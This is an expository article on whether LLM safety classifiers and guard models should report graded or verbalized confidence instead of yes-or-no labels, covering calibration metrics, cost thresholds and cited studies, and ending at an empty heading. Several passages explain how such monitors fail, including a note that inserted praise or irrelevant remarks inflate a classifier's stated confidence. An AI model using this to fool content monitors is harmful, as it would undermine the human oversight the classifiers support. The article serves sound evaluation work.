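# Verbalized Confidence in Safety Classifiers: Graded Certainty Compared with Yes-or-No Labels

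## What safety classifiers report and how their confidence is measured

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a text is harmful, breaks a policy or states something false. Companies run these classifiers on social-media posts, on the prompts people type into chatbots and on the chatbots' replies. Depending on the output, a text goes through, is blocked automatically or is sent to a human moderator. Most safety classifiers return a binary label, such as safe or unsafe. A few add a grade of certainty. In February 2025, IBM released Granite Guardian 3.2, a safety model that writes how sure it is next to each verdict (IBM, 2025). IBM and the research literature call this verbalized confidence, meaning certainty that a model writes in its output as a word or a number. Whether the added grade helps catch more harm depends on what it measures, and developers use the same few words for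 different quantities.

Two kinds of language model are used as safety classifiers. One kind, the guard model, is trained specifically to classify another model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how most guard models work. The guard model receives an instruction containing the policy, followed by either the user's prompt alone (prompt classification) or the prompt and the chatbot's reply (response classification). It generates its verdict as text, starting with the label. If the label is unsafe, it then names a category from a fixed list. The application can then refuse the request or hold back the reply, even when a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safety training, has succeeded against the chatbot.

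The format has stayed much the same since then. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, gives an overview of current guard models and again describes textual labels such as safe or unsafe, although at least one guard model now also judges another model's reasoning and explains its verdicts. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* outputs two short lines, one for the prompt and one for the response, each ending in "harmful" or "unharmful". An operator can switch on written reasoning, which appears before these lines.

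A general-purpose model can do the same job from a written instruction. The sample instruction in Google's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* lists examples of unsafe inputs, such as attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions, and tells Gemini to label an input safe or unsafe and explain its reasoning. It also includes the line "If you are unsure, say safe", so an operator who keeps that line gets the same answer for a doubtful input as for a plainly harmless one. In the first prompt in Anthropic's *Content moderation* guide, Claude receives a message and a list of forbidden categories, and must return a true-or-false field named "violation". The guide's test comments include a film review that praises an actor who "really killed it" and a threat against someone's family, which Claude has to tell apart.

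### One item, three answers

The model card for IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B* contains a small worked item. A user asks what to hide in a friend's apartment to make it stink. The assistant replies with ten suggestions, among them rotten eggs, an old fish and a used diaper, and adds that pranks which damage property are not a good idea. The classifier has to decide whether the reply is harmful. It could answer in any of these forms:

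| Form of the output | Answer to the prank item |
|---|---|
| Bare label | Yes |
| Label with a word for certainty | Yes, high |
| Label with a number from 0 to 100 | Yes, 85 |

A safety classifier might flag a text with "Yes" alone, "Yes" with "High", or "Yes" with 85. Granite Guardian 3.2 returns "Yes" with "High" in IBM's example, while the 85 is invented. An application that blocks every "Yes" treats the three answers alike. The differences matter only when an operator wants to handle some flagged texts differently from others, or to review some of the texts that passed. A bare label gives no basis for choosing among them. With high and low confidence levels like those Techzine described at the model's release, the operator has four outputs, ordered from "No, high" through "No, low" and "Yes, low" to "Yes, high". A number allows a much finer order, provided the model uses more than a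 handful of the available values.

The output of IBM's Granite Guardian series has taken several forms. Sample code for a release before version 3.3 returned the label with a probability of risk, computed from the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model generates one at a time). This is token-probability confidence, which a program calculates from the token probabilities instead of reading it in the model's text. Granite Guardian 4.1 outputs a field called "score" whose value is yes or no, according to Ollama, a distributor of downloadable models.

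### Three quantities called a score

Numerical scores are harder to interpret than yes-or-no labels because a number between 0 and 1 may represent the probability that the text is harmful, the confidence that the verdict is right, or the severity of the harm.

OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation describes a service that returns a true-or-false flag and, for each category of harm, a number from 0 to 1. OpenAI describes the number as the model's confidence that the input contains content in that category. A frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and about 0.001 for harassment. The 0.001 indicates near certainty that the frame contains no harassment, rather than uncertainty about whether it does. The number therefore works as a probability of harm, even though OpenAI calls it confidence. But Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because the services'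 scores cannot simply be interpreted as probabilities.

For a binary verdict the probability of harm and the confidence in the verdict convert into each other. Write $p$ for the probability that the text is harmful and suppose the classifier flags whenever $p$ is at least 0.5. The confidence that the verdict is right is then

$$c = \max(p,\ 1-p)$$

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark that gives general models and guard models the same flag-or-not task, computes confidence from token probabilities. If $c$ is the classifier's confidence in its label, the probability of harm $p$ is $c$ for a flagged text and $1 - c$ for an unflagged one. For example, a "safe" label at 90% confidence means a 10% probability of harm.

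Sorting texts by harm probability gives a different order from sorting them by the classifier's confidence in its label. Suppose four texts have harm probabilities of 0.97, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.02. An operator looking for the most dangerous texts would read them in that order. If the operator sorts by confidence and ignores the labels, the text at 0.02 moves ahead of the text at 0.97, because the classifier is 98% sure the first is safe and 97% sure the second is harmful. The text at 0.45 comes last, because the classifier is only 55% sure it is safe.

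The conversion assumes a threshold of one half. If an operator flags everything above 0.2, a text at 0.3 gets a flag that has only a 30% chance of being right. A model that writes its confidence also may not follow the formula. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it may return "do not flag" with a 3. Read literally as 30% confidence, that implies a 70% chance that the text is harmful. The label "high" has no numerical value until someone counts how often the verdicts marked "high" are right.

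Severity does not convert at all. The filters in Google's *Safety and content filters* return a probability score and a severity score for each category, and Google notes that content can be high on either while low on the other. In one sample output, dangerous content has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43. The prank item has a similar shape: the classifier can be very sure that the reply meets a definition of harm, and the reply is still about a smelly apartment. (Google calls the number behind the probability a "confidence score", which makes it one more use of that word for the probability of harm.)

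Some documents combine confidence and severity in a single number. Harkar, in *What is Granite Guardian?*, an explainer on IBM's site, describes a risk score for "the seriousness or likelihood" of a risk, alongside a separate confidence level. A text with a risk score of 0.5 might then be a certain but mild violation or a doubtful but grave one. A second prompt in Anthropic's guide asks for a risk level from 0 to 3, based on Claude's confidence that the message calls for moderation, and names the levels from "no risk" to "high risk". Claude rates the threat against the family as high risk, and the guide gives the danger of the threat as the reason. Claude rates a comment claiming that 5G phones control people as medium risk. That rating could mean that Claude was less sure about the comment or that the comment is less dangerous, and a moderator might want to act differently in the two cases.

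### Rating an answer and judging a text

Much of the research on stated confidence studies models that answer questions and then rate their answers. In *Confidence Bench*, for example, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. One question was about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. A model that cannot recall the word rates itself well if it notices this gap in its knowledge.

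A safety classifier judges a text that somebody else wrote. Its stated confidence is about its own verdict, which is right or wrong depending on whether it matches the label that annotators assigned under some policy. The prank item includes every relevant fact, so the uncertainty is about where the policy's line falls. A model could be good at detecting that it can't recall a word in a novel but poor at predicting how a given set of annotators would label a prank with rotten eggs. Quiz results are therefore weak evidence about moderation. Chance accuracy also differs, at 25% for a quiz question with four options and 50% for a choice between two labels.

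Hallucination detection (finding statements in a model's output that are false or unsupported by its source) lies somewhere between the two. IBM's second worked example gives the classifier a passage about Andy Warhol's film *Eat* and a reply that dates the first showing to December 24, 1922. According to the passage, Jonas Mekas first showed the film on July 16, 1964, and Mekas was born in 1922. Granite Guardian 3.2 returns "Yes" for the risk and "High" for the confidence. The classifier is still judging another text, but comparing it with a source provides a much firmer standard of correctness than "harmful" does. A developer can also ask a model to check its own reply, in which case it both judges a text and rates its own answer.

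### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A classifier has perfect calibration if, among the verdicts it gives at 80%, exactly 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, with $\hat{y}$ for the verdict, $y$ for the true label and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence, the condition is $P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$ for every $p$. No finite test contains enough verdicts at every level to check this directly, so researchers sort the verdicts into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

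$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of verdicts, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of verdicts in bin $m$; acc is the share of correct verdicts in the bin and conf the average confidence there. ECE is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size, and a perfect score is zero. Because the gaps are absolute, ECE doesn't show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report a signed calibration gap, the mean confidence minus the accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence. They also warn that ECE changes with the choice of bins.

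The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is now 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. Guessing between two labels and stating 50% each time earns 0.25, while guessing among four options and stating 25% earns 0.1875. The score for guessing therefore differs between four-option quizzes and two-label moderation, so their Brier scores should not be compared without accounting for that difference.

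Neither measure deals directly with ranking quality, which is how well a score places the right verdicts above the wrong ones, or harmful texts above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but there is an easier way to think of it. Draw one right verdict and one wrong verdict at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

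$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only the order of the scores affects it. The same calculation works for detection if harmful texts replace right verdicts, harmless texts replace wrong ones, and the probability of harm replaces confidence. A reported AUROC of 0.9 can therefore describe either how well confidence separates the classifier's right verdicts from its mistakes or how well the probability of harm separates harmful texts from harmless ones.

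Two rates describe detection at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags. A classifier that gives only yes-or-no labels has just one pair of rates. On Hu's roughly 1,400 test items, about half of them harmful, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts and 92% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless texts and 46% of the harmful ones. These rates alone don't show which model better distinguishes harmful texts from harmless ones, because one model may simply have a lower threshold for flagging.

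When two classifiers report a graded probability of harm, a researcher can adjust their thresholds until both have the same false positive rate and then compare their recall. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of harmful texts a classifier catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of harmless ones. The limit has to be low because most traffic is harmless. Even at 1%, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day would produce 10,000 false alarms in that time.

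### An example with 150 verdicts

Suppose a classifier gives 150 verdicts and states one of two confidences each time. (The figures are invented.)

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 74 | 26 | 74% |
| 60% | 50 | 33 | 17 | 66% |

With one bin for each level, the gaps are 0.16 and 0.06, and

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{100}{150}\times 0.16 + \frac{50}{150}\times 0.06 \approx 0.127$$

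The classifier's confidence is higher than its accuracy in the large group and lower in the small one. ECE depends on the choice of bins, so if a single bin had covered 50% to 100%, the two errors would have partly cancelled and the same verdicts would have given an ECE of 0.087.

The AUROC compares each of the 107 right verdicts with each of the 43 wrong ones, which makes 4,601 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 1,258 pairs (74 × 17), and the two are tied in 2,485. Counting each tie as half gives 2,500.5 out of 4,601, or about 0.54, barely above chance. Sending every 60% verdict to a human moderator would lower the error rate among the rest only from 29% to 26%. The table does not record which texts were harmful, so it can't be used to compute recall or a false positive rate.

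Replacing every 90% with 74% and every 60% with 66% reduces the ECE on these same verdicts to zero. The verdicts don't change, with 107 right and 43 wrong, and the AUROC is still 0.54 because any rescaling that keeps the confidence levels in the same order leaves it unchanged. The Brier score improves from 0.221 to 0.203, but a classifier that states 71%, its overall accuracy, for every verdict also has an ECE of zero and has a Brier score of 0.204. The two rescaled confidence levels therefore carry almost no more information than a constant, and the original levels scored worse than one.

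In practice an operator fits the correction on one set of labelled texts and applies it to others. A common method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each confidence, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a single number $T$. With $T$ at about 2.1, the 90% in the invented example becomes 74% and the 60% becomes 55%. This corrects the large group, makes the small one somewhat more underconfident, and leaves an ECE of 0.037. Hu applied the method to the token-probability confidence of six general-purpose models and reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any label or the order of confidence. Rescaling cannot separate right verdicts from wrong ones that have the same confidence, such as the 74 right and 26 wrong verdicts at the upper level of the example.

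## The case for asking a classifier how certain it is

The main argument for asking a classifier to grade its confidence in each label is that extra information, used sensibly, should never leave anyone worse off, since an operator can always ignore the grade. A grade also lets the operator choose among thresholds. Moderators can read it without knowing any statistics, and a model can write it even when its provider hides the token probabilities. These last two advantages motivated the papers that first proposed the idea, in which models rated their own answers to questions.

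### Confidence in words

The idea goes back to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022). They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to answer an arithmetic problem and then state its confidence as a percentage or as one of five words. To make the training examples, they sorted addition and subtraction problems by type and difficulty, measured how often GPT-3 got each kind right, and used that share as the target confidence. The choice of words hardly mattered, because each word took its meaning from the accuracy attached to it. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" even worked very slightly better than "low" and "high".

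Lin and colleagues objected to token probabilities because these measure uncertainty about wording. If a model can phrase a claim in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the model is nearly sure of the claim. This objection has less force for a safety classifier, which usually has only one way to write "unsafe". They also argued that stated confidence works with any model that outputs language and that a person with no technical background can ask for it, and this argument applies directly to safety classifiers.

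Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, skipped the training. They prompted five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Companies generally did not reveal token probabilities for such models, so for comparison the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the confidence score. Stated confidence often halved the ECE. On trivia questions, for example, GPT-3.5's ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.068. But stated confidence was not much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, which is higher when a model is most accurate where it is most confident, only rose from 0.869 to 0.879.

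Some of the largest gains came from asking for several guesses with a probability for each. On science questions, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.234 with one guess and 0.065 with four. A classifier that labels content safe or unsafe has only two possible answers, so this gain may not carry over to moderation.

Lack of access to token probabilities is also a weaker reason to ask for stated confidence than it was for Tian and colleagues. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen models on content moderation, and all the models they used supplied token probabilities. Their prompts still asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 and for one of five bands from very low to very high. Citing earlier work, they describe token probabilities as more accurate but requiring a fitted threshold, and stated confidence as a reasonable signal that needs no setup.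 For a small operator without labelled data, avoiding that setup could matter more than whether token probabilities are available.

There is some evidence that readers understand and respond to graded language. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 0% of the time when it was introduced by "I am not confident, maybe it's", 64% of the time with "I'm fairly certain it's", and 96% with "I am certain it's". But the rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", which many writers would use interchangeably. A fixed vocabulary of "high" and "low" removes this variety, although readers can still disagree about what "high" means.

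### Confidence levels in a product

IBM said verbalized confidence in Granite Guardian 3.2 gives a more nuanced assessment of risk that reflects the ambiguity in safety monitoring. Techzine said the feature helps developers decide whether to trust or reject a result.

The model card gives operators little help interpreting the word. IBM reports an overall F1 (a combined measure of recall and the share of flags that are correct) of 0.784 on harm benchmarks and an average AUC of 0.84 on hallucination benchmarks, but no error rate for "High" or any other level. It refers users who want finer control over thresholds to a separate guide on token-level risk probabilities. IBM's sample code for the later version 3.3 looks for a yes or no token and has a setting for log-probabilities.

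A different IBM release does define its levels. The *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct* page describes an add-on that makes a general-purpose model state its certainty in ten steps, from 5% to 95%. IBM defines each percentage as the approximate share of answers at that step that are correct. The add-on rates answers and is not a safety classifier, but an operator would need this kind of definition for "high" and "low".

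### Why more information should not hurt

The formal version of the argument comes from statistics. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied sources of evidence about an unknown fact. For a safety classifier, the fact is whether a text is harmful and the evidence is the classifier's output. One source is more informative than another if its user can achieve any expected loss achievable with the other, however the user weighs each kind of mistake. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone could produce the second source's signal from the first's without learning more about the fact. Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, describes this as "forgetting some information". For example, deleting "high" from "Yes, high" leaves a yes-or-no label.

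If the best decision rule is used in each case, a classifier's graded outputs lead to no greater loss than its bare labels. Someone who has the grades can ignore them and apply the best rule for bare labels, which treats every text the same way as before and so produces the same loss. The best rule available to them therefore can't produce a greater loss.

The guarantee covers adding a grade to an existing label, but not comparing one classifier's graded score with another classifier's label. For questions with two possible answers, such as harmful or harmless, Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another for every set of losses, the other must be a degraded version of it. In Tamuz's example, a noisy continuous measurement is better than a yes-or-no signal for every purpose only when the yes-or-no signal is inaccurate enough. A weak classifier that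 writes numbers from 0 to 100 can therefore be worse than a strong one that writes yes or no, at least for some operators.

Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that, in problems with two possible answers, two signals can be compared by their rates of the two kinds of error, which for a classifier are false positives and misses. The more informative signal gives at least as much recall at every false positive rate, if necessary by flagging some borderline texts at random. Measuring recall at a fixed false positive rate therefore directly tests whether a grade adds anything to a yes-or-no label.

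### How costs set the threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, a miss costs $c_{FN}$ and a right verdict costs nothing. If a text is harmful with probability $p$, flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, because the flag is a mistake only if the text is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

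If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one sixth, and the operator should flag many texts that are probably harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form of the rule and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. The threshold can also be above one half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to the allocation of donor kidneys. Its main results treat a miss as half as bad as a false positive, which makes the threshold two thirds.

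Elkan notes that the cost of an error can differ from case to case, as when the loss from a fraudulent payment depends on its size. The same is true in moderation, where missing instructions for a weapon may be far worse for a service than missing an insult. Priorities also differ between services, such as a chatbot for children and an archive for historians. Each of these cases needs its own threshold, but a yes-or-no label applies the same one to all of them.

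### Ten thousand texts and four outputs

A hypothetical example shows how useful a confidence grade can be. A classifier judges 10,000 texts, 200 of them harmful, and marks its confidence in each verdict as high or low.

| Output | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, high | 120 | 98 | 55% |
| Unsafe, low | 40 | 392 | 9.3% |
| Safe, low | 24 | 784 | 3.0% |
| Safe, high | 16 | 8,526 | 0.2% |

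An operator who sees only the labels and follows them flags 650 texts. That makes 490 false alarms and leaves 40 misses. An operator who sees the grades and knows the last column can compare each row with the cost threshold. With a false alarm costing 1, the results are:

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Outputs to flag | Total cost, label only | Total cost, with grade | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
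| 5 | 16.7% | Unsafe, high | 690 | 498 | 192 |
| 20 | 4.8% | Unsafe, high and low | 1,290 | 1,290 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.0% | Unsafe, high and low; safe, low | 2,490 | 2,074 | 416 |

If a miss is as bad as 5 false alarms, the operator does better to let the "unsafe, low" texts through. This avoids 392 false alarms and adds 40 misses, which are equivalent to 200 false alarms, so the net gain is 192. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the operator does better to flag the "safe, low" texts as well, because this adds 784 false alarms but catches 24 more unsafe texts, which is equivalent to avoiding 1,200 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the best rule is to follow the label. The same is true for any value between 9.8 and about 32.7, so an operator in that range gains nothing from the grade.

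*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a binary label combined with statistics on how often each value is right is already a calibrated score with two levels. Here "unsafe" means a 25% probability of harm and "safe" means 0.4%. An operator can use those two numbers to decide whether to follow the label, flag everything or flag nothing, and following the label is the best option at all three costs in the table. But the operator can't set a threshold that separates items with the same label.

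The "unsafe, high" verdicts are right only 55% of the time. If "high" is taken to mean 90%, the classifier is badly overconfident, but its grade still saves money at two of the three costs. It does so because the rows differ and the operator knows the figures in the last column.

### What the argument assumes

The saving requires that asking for a grade doesn't change the verdict, that the operator knows the error rate at each grade, that these rates hold on new content, and that the grades vary. The invented table assumes all four conditions, but a real classifier needs separate evidence for each.

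Asking for confidence could change the verdict. Lin and colleagues ruled this out by keeping GPT-3's original answers and training only the confidence attached to them. Some of Tian and colleagues' prompts asked for the answer and the probability together, while others asked for the probability in a second turn, after the model had answered. Granite Guardian 3.2 writes its label before the confidence word, so the word cannot affect the label. But the label could still change, because an instruction that mentions confidence comes before it, and training a model to add the word changes the model. If the labels get worse as a result, the old label is no longer a degraded version of the new output, so Blackwell's guarantee does not apply.

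Confidence words can lead to worse decisions than the bare label if the operator doesn't know their error rates. In the example, an operator who reads "high" as 90% sure and "low" as 60% sure would take "safe, low" to mean a 40% probability of harm. With a miss costing 5, this operator flags everything except the "safe, high" texts, for a total cost of 1,354, nearly twice the bare label's 690. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, proved that the best rule based on a score alone is to replace each value with its measured frequency of harm and then apply the cost threshold. In this setting, their formula for the avoidable loss on a wrongly treated text is the sum of the two costs multiplied by the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. The loss is 664 for the 808 "safe, low" texts and 192 for the 432 "unsafe, low" texts, which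 together account for the whole gap between the operator's 1,354 and the best rule's 498.

Tian and colleagues measured how much this replacement helps when models express confidence in words. They had models choose from phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain", then converted the phrases into probabilities using either a survey of 123 people or the models' own accuracy on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4 on science questions, the ECE was 0.148 with the survey values and 0.028 with the values based on accuracy. The operator needs labelled examples to measure accuracy, so the signal loses part of its appeal, which is that it works without setup.

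Even correct error rates can go out of date. Suppose harmful texts in the example rise from 2% of traffic to 10%, while the classifier treats harmful and harmless texts exactly as before. The "unsafe, low" group is now 36% harmful. An operator who weights a miss at 5 and still lets that group through has a total loss of 2,090, compared with 1,450 for one who follows the label. Elkan shows how to recompute the probabilities when only the share of positive cases has changed, so an operator who notices the rise can correct for it. A change in the content is harder to correct for. The 55% for "unsafe, high" is an average, and it would change if the mix of texts in that group changed. For example, the group might combine direct threats that are nearly always harmful with quoted slurs that seldom are.

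Lin and colleagues tested this condition on arithmetic. They trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy was 21%, then gave it questions with several correct answers, where its median accuracy was 65%. On these easier questions, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the 0.341 of a constant fitted to the training problems. But the stated confidence was too low, and it was much less well calibrated than on the training problems. On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153, and the probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.104, better than both.

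A good average can also hide large errors on particular tasks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, inferred models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models passed a decision to a person. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80% and its accuracy was 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on one set of loan decisions to 27 points too high on one set of Wikipedia comments. The models didn't state these estimates as numbers, but an operator who pooled error rates across tasks would have the same problem.

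Finally, the classifier's stated confidence must vary, and it must vary with how often the verdicts are wrong. If the classifier wrote "high" after every verdict, the four rows of the example would become two, and the saving would be zero at every cost. Its ECE could still be zero, like that of the constant 71% in the example with 150 verdicts. If it attached "low" to a random third of its verdicts, the high and low groups under each label would have the same share of harmful texts, and no threshold could separate them.

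## The case for a plain label and the case for token probabilities

Some practitioners ask a model only for a yes or a no, because an operator may lack the time or the labelled texts to measure the error rate behind each grade of confidence. Others want a grade but see no reason for the model to write one, because the probability of the yes or no token already serves as a grade. An operator can do both by asking for a bare label and reading its token probability, so stated confidence has to outperform that combination.

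### Why ask only for yes or no

A filter in front of a chatbot either passes a prompt on or blocks it, so someone has to choose a threshold that turns any grade into a yes or a no. If the operator will never move that threshold, the model may as well apply it and output a plain label. The operator can still shift the model's cutoff by rewording the policy, as Google does in its sample instruction by telling the model to answer "safe" if unsure. This argument for a plain label is strong when blocking is automatic, but weaker when there is a third option, such as human review or a slower and better classifier.

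Training sets and tests are usually binary too. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that label text under a policy the operator supplies. In OpenAI's internal test, a model gets credit for a text only if its labels match the reference labels for every policy in the prompt. The larger model did this 46.3% of the time. Given that figure, a developer could reasonably work on making the labels more accurate before adding a confidence grade to them. OpenAI also notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than these models.

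Another argument is that people and models answer yes-or-no questions more consistently. *AI Evals*, an FAQ by Husain and Shankar (2025), recommends pass-or-fail verdicts over 1-to-5 ratings for testing AI products. *LLM Evals* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, gives the same advice, arguing that a binary verdict forces the annotator to commit, needs one definition instead of five, and produces higher agreement with smaller samples.

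Some data supports using fewer levels. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, compared model judges with human annotators on a three-level scale with partial credit and on a two-level scale. Agreement, measured by an F1 averaged over the labels, was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. But fewer levels make agreement easier by arithmetic alone. Two raters who agree on a three-level grade still agree after two of the levels are merged, and some pairs who disagreed now match, so the share of matching verdicts can't fall. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also notes contrary evidence from research on human raters, who have tended to rate machine-written text more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones.

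A direct yes-or-no question can also shift the threshold at which a model says yes. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models judge whether a passage was relevant to a search query. Models that answered yes or no overrated passages more often than models that gave a grade, which the researchers then converted to yes or no. If safety classifiers behave the same way, a yes-or-no question would produce more false alarms than a graded one, though relevance and harm are different judgements.

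Still, a plain label can work well. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, researchers at CeSIA, an AI safety organisation, asked general-purpose models of early 2025 to classify prompts as harmful or benign. These models beat the specialised products on a score that gives half its weight to false positives, though CeSIA did not compare output formats. In a follow-up with only 100 prompts, three models voted, and the best detection rate rose from 90% to 94%. The number of "harmful" votes, from zero to three, would itself be a graded score, obtained without asking any model to state its confidence.

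### Trusting a grade that nobody has checked

Stated confidence can do harm if people believe it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on a hard quiz with ten options per question. The models were right only 16% to 29% of the time, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. A quiz that hard is close to a worst case and is weak evidence about moderation, but operators should fear the same failure, in which a model reports high confidence in an answer that is nearly a guess.

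Stated confidence also changes with text that is irrelevant to the verdict. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, put short remarks in front of classification questions and asked three models for a confidence from 0 to 10. Praise raised the average from 8.43 to 8.81, and irrelevant remarks raised it to 8.65. The correlation with token-probability confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.13 with praise and 0.18 with irrelevant remarks. A moderation prompt always contains text by a stranger, who could add such remarks on purpose. Rewording the confidence question also affects stated confidence. On a robustness measure in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence scored 0.986 when only the request for an answer changed and 0.913 when the request for confidence changed.

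Confidence words can still be useful, and the objection applies only to those that nobody has checked against reference labels. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), models labelled descriptions of laboratory tests and marked their confidence. On one task, at most 10% of the high-confidence labels disagreed with the reference, and the disagreement rate was higher at lower confidence levels.

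A "cannot tell" answer seems like a compromise between a label and a grade, but a model may never use it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave this option to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities over a list of options instead of writing text. Jev never chose it in 8,798 yes-or-no judgements.

### How the scale affects the judgement

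If an operator wants a grade, the choice of scale matters. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They used the intraclass correlation to measure agreement between the average human score and the average model score. This correlation reaches 1 only if the scores match in value, not just in order.

| Scale | All items | Toxicity items |
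|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.832 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.834 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale overall and on the toxicity items, but the 0–100 scale did best on sentence similarity and the 0–10 scale on open-ended chat answers. Each of the six sets had only 25 items, so a gap of 0.03 on toxicity is weak evidence.

The result is evidence against the assumption that a finer scale is always better. Li and colleagues tested no binary scale, so it doesn't favour a plain label. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, such as 3.5 out of 5, so the study doesn't cleanly compare coarse scales with fine ones. They were rating properties such as toxicity or quality, not their own certainty. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) varied the number of levels and found five modestly more reliable than three, with no consistent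 gain from seven. About five levels is therefore a sensible starting point for a severity score, but both papers are only indirect evidence about stated confidence.

A November 2026 study of Jev is closer to the question, because it tests whether confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, took the probability Jev gave to its chosen answer as its confidence and computed the AUROC for detecting errors:

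| Question put to Jev | Form of the answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Is this exam answer correct? | Yes or no | 0.839 |
| Do the passages support this sentence? | Yes or no | 0.740 |
| Which of two responses is better? | Choice of two | 0.682 |
| How good is this response? | Five levels | 0.599 |
| How good is this summary? | Three levels | 0.550 |

Confidence worked better for yes-or-no questions than for ratings, but the tasks differ in more than their format. The quality of a response is partly a matter of taste, unlike the correctness of an exam answer. The third and fourth rows come closest to a controlled comparison because they use the same responses and human ratings. The gap between them is only 0.08, and the pairwise test left out pairs with equal ratings, which are probably the hardest. Exact matching also puts the five-level scale at a disadvantage, because when people gave a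 4, it counts a 3 as just as wrong as a 1.

The practical difference was still large. Keeping only judgements with at least 0.9 confidence left 47% of the exam verdicts, which were 98.5% accurate, but only 3.8% of the five-level ratings, which were 62.9% accurate. Because Jev's confidence is a probability and not something it writes, the study supports asking a binary question and attaching a continuous score to the answer, rather than using a label alone or a confidence word.

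### Whether asking for confidence changes the verdict

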